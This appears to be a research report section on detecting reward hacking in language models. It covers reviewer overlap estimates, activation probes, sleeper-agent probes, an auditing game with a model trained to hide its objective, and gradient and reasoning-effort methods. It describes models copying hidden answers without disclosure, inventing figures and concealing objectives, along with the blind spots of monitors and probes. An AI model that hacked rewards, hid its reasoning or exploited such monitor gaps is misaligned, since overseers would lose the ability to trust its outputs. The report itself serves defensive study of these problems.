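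Even the natural hacks are not a random sample of those that occurred, because GPT-5.6 Sol first searched the records for suspicious behaviour and people then checked what it had found. On the finished benchmark, the same model found an average of 68.6% of the hacking commands per record. That task was somewhat different, but the model probably missed some natural hacks in the first search too, so the benchmark lacks them.

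*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined data from eleven public sources, including TRACE, and tested six models on 5,021 outputs from six of those sources. The best model had an AUROC of 0.962, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen hack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest output about 96% of the time. False-alarm rates ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano, or about 22 and 346 false alarms among 980 honest outputs.

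The overall score hides a large drop in sensitivity on two sources, TRACE and METR's MALT, which contain long records of agents using tools. For the four strongest models that Quan and colleagues tested on all six sources, sensitivity was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on these two than on the other four. The sources also differed in record length, tasks, kinds of hack and how the hacks arose, so the drop does not isolate the effect of planting hacks.

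A drop of that size would still mislead an evaluator who seeded only simple hacks. If reviewers caught 90% of the seeded hacks but 65% of the hacks that agents actually produce, and they found 13 of the agents' hacks, the evaluator would estimate a total of about 14 instead of 20.

### Estimating missed hacks from two reviewers

Two reviewers who search the same outputs independently can provide an estimate of how many hacks there are, without any seeded hacks. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many of the next catch have marks.

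Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 hacks, the second finds 30, and 24 hacks are on both lists. The first reviewer found 24 of the second's 30 hacks, or 80%. If that is also their success rate on hacks in general, the 40 they found are 80% of the total, so the total is 50. In general, if the reviewers find a and b hacks, and m of them are the same, the estimate is

ab / m = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50.

| | Second reviewer found | Second reviewer missed | Total |
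|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| First reviewer missed | 6 | 4 (estimated) | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The reviewers found 46 different hacks between them, so an estimated four remain unseen. The lists should include only confirmed hacks. If the first reviewer had added ten invented faults, the formula would have given an estimated total of (50 × 30) / 24 = 62.5.

The calculation also assumes that each reviewer is equally likely to catch a hack whether or not the other catches it. This assumption often fails because some hacks are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 80 hacks, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easier half and 10% of the harder half. On average, each finds 40 hacks, and they have 32.8 in common. The estimate is then about 49 hacks, even though each reviewer had some chance of finding every hack.

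Reviewers with different skills cause the opposite error. If one catches 90% of programming faults and 10% of invented facts, and the other does the reverse, they will find few of the same hacks. With 40 hacks of each kind, the estimate rises to about 222, when the true total is 80. Their overlap is a much worse guide to the total, but these reviewers are a much better choice for finding hacks, because together they find about 73 of the 80.

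| Hacks present | First finds | Second finds | Both find | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, reviewers independent | 40 | 30 | 24 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 easy and 40 hard | 40 | 40 | 32.8 | 49 | 80 |
| 80, reviewers with opposite strengths | 40 | 40 | 7.2 | 222 | 80 |
| The first 50, plus 30 that neither can see | 40 | 30 | 24 | 50 | 80 |

In the last row, both reviewers miss the 30 extra hacks because of a shared blind spot, so the three numbers in the formula stay the same. The formula still estimates 50 hacks in total, with four unseen, but there are actually 80, with 34 unseen. The first reviewer's real sensitivity is 50%, although the overlap suggests 80%.

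A third reviewer, like an extra labeller, helps only if they can see some of the 30 hacks that the first two cannot. Reviewers with similar origins are likely to share blind spots. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on judgements from the same group of labellers that it later helped, and in debate training the solver and critic were the same model. Paying such reviewers more might lead them to find the four remaining hacks that the formula predicts, but it would not help them find the other 30. The formula would give the same estimate if there were 300 such hacks.

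## Looking for reward hacking inside the model

Reviewers who share a blind spot miss the same hacks because they all judge the same outputs. A model's internal calculations are a different kind of evidence, since two outputs can look the same to every reviewer even if the model produced them differently.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. The prompt contained the correct answer to a problem, 6, disguised as an ID number. The model wrote a plausible solution that arrived at 6 and never mentioned the hint. Without the hint, it answered 5. A labeller who read only the solution would probably approve it, as they would if the model had calculated the answer instead of copying it. But the difference between copying and calculating could be visible inside the model.

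A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations and often thousands long, and passes it to the next layer. Anyone with the model's weights can record these activations, but outside testers often can't, because they can only send requests and read the replies.

Activations don't reveal every hack. The monitor in the proofs by Moya, Thornley and Lin failed even though it could read the model's parameters. Suppose a model makes up the figure of 62% for a report it has never seen. Its calculations are the same whether or not the report contains that figure. Internal evidence may show that the model guessed, but somebody still has to open the report to check the figure.

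### How researchers train and test a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations to predict a property of its behaviour. Researchers usually build one in five steps:

1. They collect outputs and label each one as a hack or as honest.
2. They run the model on these outputs and record the activations at one or more layers.
3. They fit a formula that turns the activations into a probability that the output is a hack.
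4. They choose a threshold, such as 50%, above which the probe flags an output.
5. They compare the probe's flags with the labels on outputs that they did not use for training.

The formula in the third step is often logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))).

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights (one for each activation), and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. For example, with two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and b = −1, w·h + b is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability is about 82%. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels.

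Researchers often summarise the test with the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random hack above a random honest output. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. A probe with a high AUROC can still be of little use when hacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are hacks. The probe ranks 1% of the honest outputs above all the hacks and the other 99% below them. The AUROC is 99%, but an evaluator who started with the most suspicious outputs would read 999 honest ones before reaching the first hack.

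### A probe that works while the model is writing

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested probes on Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a control version of each model on ordinary instructions and answers, and a hacking version on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the way a task is scored. They also fine-tuned four versions of each model on mixtures of the two datasets.

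Before training the probes, they passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use these because individual features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. A logistic regression for each of the last four layers then gave every token a probability of hacking. The monitor averaged these probabilities over the tokens and layers, and flagged the response if the average was at least 50%.

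To train the probes, activations from the hacking version counted as hacks and activations from the control version counted as honest, so nobody labelled individual answers. For the test, GPT-4o judged which answers were hacks, so this stage used no human labels either.

Wilhelm and colleagues report agreement with GPT-4o as an F1 score, which is

F1 = 2C / (2C + M + A),

where C is the number of hacks caught, M the number missed and A the number of false alarms.

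| Share of hacking examples in the fine-tuning data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The probes were not trained on activations from the four mixed versions, so these are fairly good results. But an F1 score does not determine sensitivity. A score of 0.76 could mean that the probe caught 76 of 100 hacks and raised 24 false alarms, or that it caught all 100 and raised 63. The scores of 1.000 in the first row presumably just mean that the probe and GPT-4o both labeled every answer honest, since the formula gives 0/0 if a control model never hacks and the probe never flags it.

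Using GPT-4o as the standard creates a bigger problem. Researchers look inside a model to find hacks that a reader of the output would miss. But if the probe correctly flagged a hack that GPT-4o had missed, the test would count the flag as a false alarm. A probe that detected more hacks than GPT-4o could therefore score lower than one that repeated all of GPT-4o's mistakes.

The average probability of hacking rose with the share of hacking examples in the fine-tuning data, though less steadily for Qwen. A good hack detector would show this pattern, but so might a probe that detected only the writing style of the School of Reward Hacks dataset. The training labels recorded only which version of the model was running, so they could not distinguish a hack detector from a style detector.

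The timing of the signal also differed between models. When the models reasoned in writing before they answered, Llama's probability of hacking started high and declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. A monitor that checked only the first few dozen tokens would work better on Llama than on Qwen. Where the signal appears early, developers could stop a response before the user sees the answer, which no labeller can do.

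### What a probe can miss

#### Hacks that the labels call honest

Suppose researchers train a probe on the 1,000 outputs in the table at the start of the report, where labellers caught 60 hacks and missed 40. The 40 missed hacks are labelled honest, so training pushes the probe to give them low scores. The probe then learns to reproduce the labellers' mistakes as well as their correct judgments.

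The probe may not reproduce its labels perfectly. If the model produces all 100 hacks in a similar way internally, the probe could give high scores to some of the 40 that the labellers missed. A test against the same labels would count these as false alarms. Experts should therefore check a probe's apparent false alarms before anyone retrains it to remove them, because some could be real hacks.

#### Errors that the model does not represent as errors

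RLHF rewards a model for human approval, and a model can become more convincing without calculating whether its answers are right. For example, it might write a program that passes every simple test a student writes but fails on large integers. The model may have learned that programs of this kind earn a reward, without representing in its activations which large integers the program handles correctly. The same kind of calculation would then produce both its right and wrong programs, so a probe could not distinguish them.

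A model can invent a plausible figure without representing the true one, whereas the predictor in the diamond vault has to represent the tampering.

If evaluators counted such outputs as errors rather than hacks, the probe's record would look better, but a developer would still need to know how many approved outputs failed.

#### A probe's own miss rate

When a probe flags nothing, the strength of that evidence against reward hacking depends on the probe's sensitivity, just as the strength of the evidence from clean labels depends on the labellers' sensitivity. Researchers can measure a probe's sensitivity only on outputs they already know to be hacks. They can use seeded hacks, but the estimate applies to natural hacks only if the model produces both through similar internal processes.

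A probe can still reduce the number of hacks that go undetected. Suppose labellers miss 40 of 100 hacks and a probe misses 10. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, both miss about four hacks. If the probe misses only hacks that labellers also miss, both miss ten, and the labellers catch nothing that the probe doesn't. A probe trained on the labellers' verdicts is more likely to miss the same hacks they do, so the number missed by both is more likely to be close to ten.

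### The same kind of probe on two misleading models

Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe that works on a planted fault also works on faults that arise in ordinary training. The planted fault was in a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write subtly flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a very simple probe could detect this model's flawed programs with an AUROC of 99.3%.

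MacDiarmid and colleagues built their probe without any examples of flawed code. They gave the model two short conversations in which a person asks whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" gave a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a program, they measured how far the model's activations on it lay in that direction. Because this method doesn't use labellers' verdicts on programs, the probe cannot reproduce their mistakes.

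Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method by replacing the single direction with a small neural network. They searched over layers and training settings and reported the best result for each model. This probe worked well on the sleeper agent, but on the models they had trained with RLHF it did little better than guessing.

One likely reason is that the sleeper agent has to detect the trigger and then write a different kind of code, so its activations must differ between its two modes. RLHF did not train the other models to switch modes in this way. The question-answering models may also have had no way to represent their wrong answers as wrong if, as critics of the experiment found, they lacked access to the part of the story that contained the answer.

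Reporting only the best result favours the probe, so its failure is unlikely to be due to one poor choice of settings. A different method or more training data might still have found useful information in the activations. The failure does show how badly a validation result can transfer. An evaluator who had tested this probe only on the sleeper agent would have had good reason to trust it. On the RLHF-trained models, it would have flagged right and wrong outputs at similar rates, so Youden's J would have been close to zero and correcting for known errors could not have produced a useful estimate.

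### Searching for a planted objective

Probes test for a property researchers have chosen in advance. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) examined whether people could find a problem without first knowing what it was.

One group of researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents, such as news articles and abstracts, which claimed that reward models overrate 52 particular behaviours, including adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. They then rewarded the model for 47 of the behaviours, and it began to show the other five as well. The researchers concluded that its objective was to do whatever it had learned that reward models rate highly. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

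Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model.

| Team | Access to the model | Training data | Sparse autoencoders | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights | Yes | Allowed | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights | Yes | Allowed | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights, but used only its replies | Yes | Not allowed | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Replies only | No | Not possible | Over 70 | No |

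All three successful teams identified the objective by finding the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 text sequences in the pretraining data they received. One researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which sparse autoencoder features became active. One feature responded to text about the biases of reward models, and the invented documents were among the training text that activated it most strongly.

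Team 2 first talked to the model and listed its odd habits, then used a similar method. Team 3 found the documents by searching for a fictional name that happened to recur in them, a method that would be unlikely to help in a real audit. Just after that, the team got other search terms from the model. It wrote the opening words of the model's replies to look like private notes about what not to mention, and the model's continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study.

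Team 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviours. It noticed clues, such as the model rating its own tendency to flatter at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but without training data it had too many possible explanations to rule out.

#### How much the internal tools helped

Team 1, the fastest team, looked inside the model, but Marks and colleagues later found that it had not needed to. They used a small, unrelated language model to search the training data for passages similar in meaning to the sentence Team 1 had used, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. Because this search did not use the model under investigation, Team 1's success does not establish that the autoencoder revealed anything hidden in that model.

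Other tests after the game gave better evidence for the internal tools. Searching for passages similar to an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, usually failed, but the relevant features were often active when the model processed such examples. The researchers also looked at the marker that opens the model's turn in a conversation. Across 100 ordinary requests, 83 features were active on this marker more than 90% of the time, and two of them concerned the biases of reward models. A person could read through all 83 in a day. But these tests were not blind, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor might not have thought of them.

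#### What a planted objective leaves open

The game made the search easier in ways that a real audit might not. The invented documents stated the biases outright, which gave the teams text to find and probably gave the autoencoder a clearer concept to learn. A tendency picked up gradually from millions of rewards may not correspond to any document, or to a concept people have named. The teams also had instructions to look for concerning behaviours and their causes. But the game may have been harder in one respect, because the researchers had trained the model to keep its objective secret.

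The researchers could mark Team 4's report as a failure because they knew what the objective was. If nobody had planted the objective, more than 70 hours of work without finding one would have looked reassuring. How reassuring it should be depends on how often a team with that access finds that kind of objective when there is one, and one failed attempt is too little to estimate that rate. The three successes by teams with data access do not establish the rate for such teams either, because all three were looking for the same objective.

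### Other internal signals

#### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues look at gradients instead of activations. For a given prompt and written reasoning, the gradient describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that reasoning more likely. Their method calculates the gradient for a small set of weights added to five layers, then compresses it into a short list of numbers called a fingerprint. Reasoning that reads similarly can have different fingerprints.

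An algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. An expert then reads the 16 outputs closest to the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacks. In the experiments, a strong language model served as the expert. This method requires far fewer labels than an ordinary probe, but the expert still has to notice something suspicious in the outputs.

For mathematics and programming, the researchers identified hacks by replacing the correct answer in the hidden hint with a wrong one. If the model was right with the correct hint and wrong with the false one, it had relied on the hint. This test does not depend on how convincing the reasoning looks, so it can expose hacks that a labeller would approve. But researchers can only run it if they know where the hint is. In a third task, multiple-choice logic questions, the loophole was that a model could guess the right answer,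 and GPT-5 judged whether its reasoning was sound.

The fingerprints had an F1 score of around 80% for both programming and logic. A language model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of hacking scored about 10% for programming and 40% for logic. In mathematics, the fingerprints also detected hacking early in training, before it was common. Their F1 score fell once more than 90% of the outputs were hacks, because the clustering algorithm tends to split outputs into groups of more equal size. The algorithm would also produce two clusters from a model that never hacked, so the clusters alone cannot show that hacking is absent.

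The researchers then used the fingerprints to select mathematics solutions for further training. Of the selected solutions, 88% passed the test with changed hints. The resulting model solved 37.1% of problems without relying on hints, compared with 30.5% before this training and 48.4% for a model that had never had hints to exploit. The method clearly helped, but training on the solutions it selects also reinforces the hacks among them.

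#### Reasoning effort

A model that copies an answer needs less reasoning than one that works it out. An earlier method called TRACE, unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, uses this difference. It cuts off the model's written reasoning at various points and makes the model answer immediately. If the model already gets the reward after a small part of its reasoning, it probably didn't need the rest, which suggests it took a shortcut.

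In tests by Wang, Pham and colleagues, TRACE had an F1 score of about 60% for programming and logic, and at most 53% in the early stages of the mathematics training. It needs no labelled hacks, so labellers' blind spots cannot affect it directly. However, easy problems also take little reasoning, and a hack that takes a lot of work, such as a long argument for a false conclusion, might not look like a shortcut.

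Developers can also read a model's reasoning, but it may leave out what the model did, as in the solution that never mentioned the hint. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had decreased, so this evidence may become less useful.

#### Reconstructing what training rewarded

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to work out what a model learned to pursue by comparing its answers before and after RLHF. They train a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set in which the others come from the original model. The network's score for an answer can serve as a reconstructed reward. In theory, this score equals the logarithm of how many times more likely training made the answer, plus a constant for each request. For example, if training raised an answer's probability from 2% to 15%, a factor of 7.5, the logarithm adds about 2 points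 to the score.

The method needs only samples of the model's answers, not access to its activations. It applies a sparse autoencoder to the separate network and breaks each score down into features, such as repetition or unnecessary warnings. It marks a feature as a sign of hacking if that feature adds unusually large amounts to the scores of known hacks.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on three known problems, which were over-optimisation of an artificial reward, answers that were too long, and refusals of harmless requests. The AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules designed for each problem, such as measuring length, and 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward model's score.

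The method requires roughly 100 to 500 examples of known hacks, which the paper acknowledges limits its use against unanticipated ones. The reconstructed reward could still provide a clue. If RLHF had taught a model to support its answers with invented figures, the network might learn a feature for precise statistics and show that training had favoured them. The result would be the same if the figures were genuine, so someone would still have to check them.
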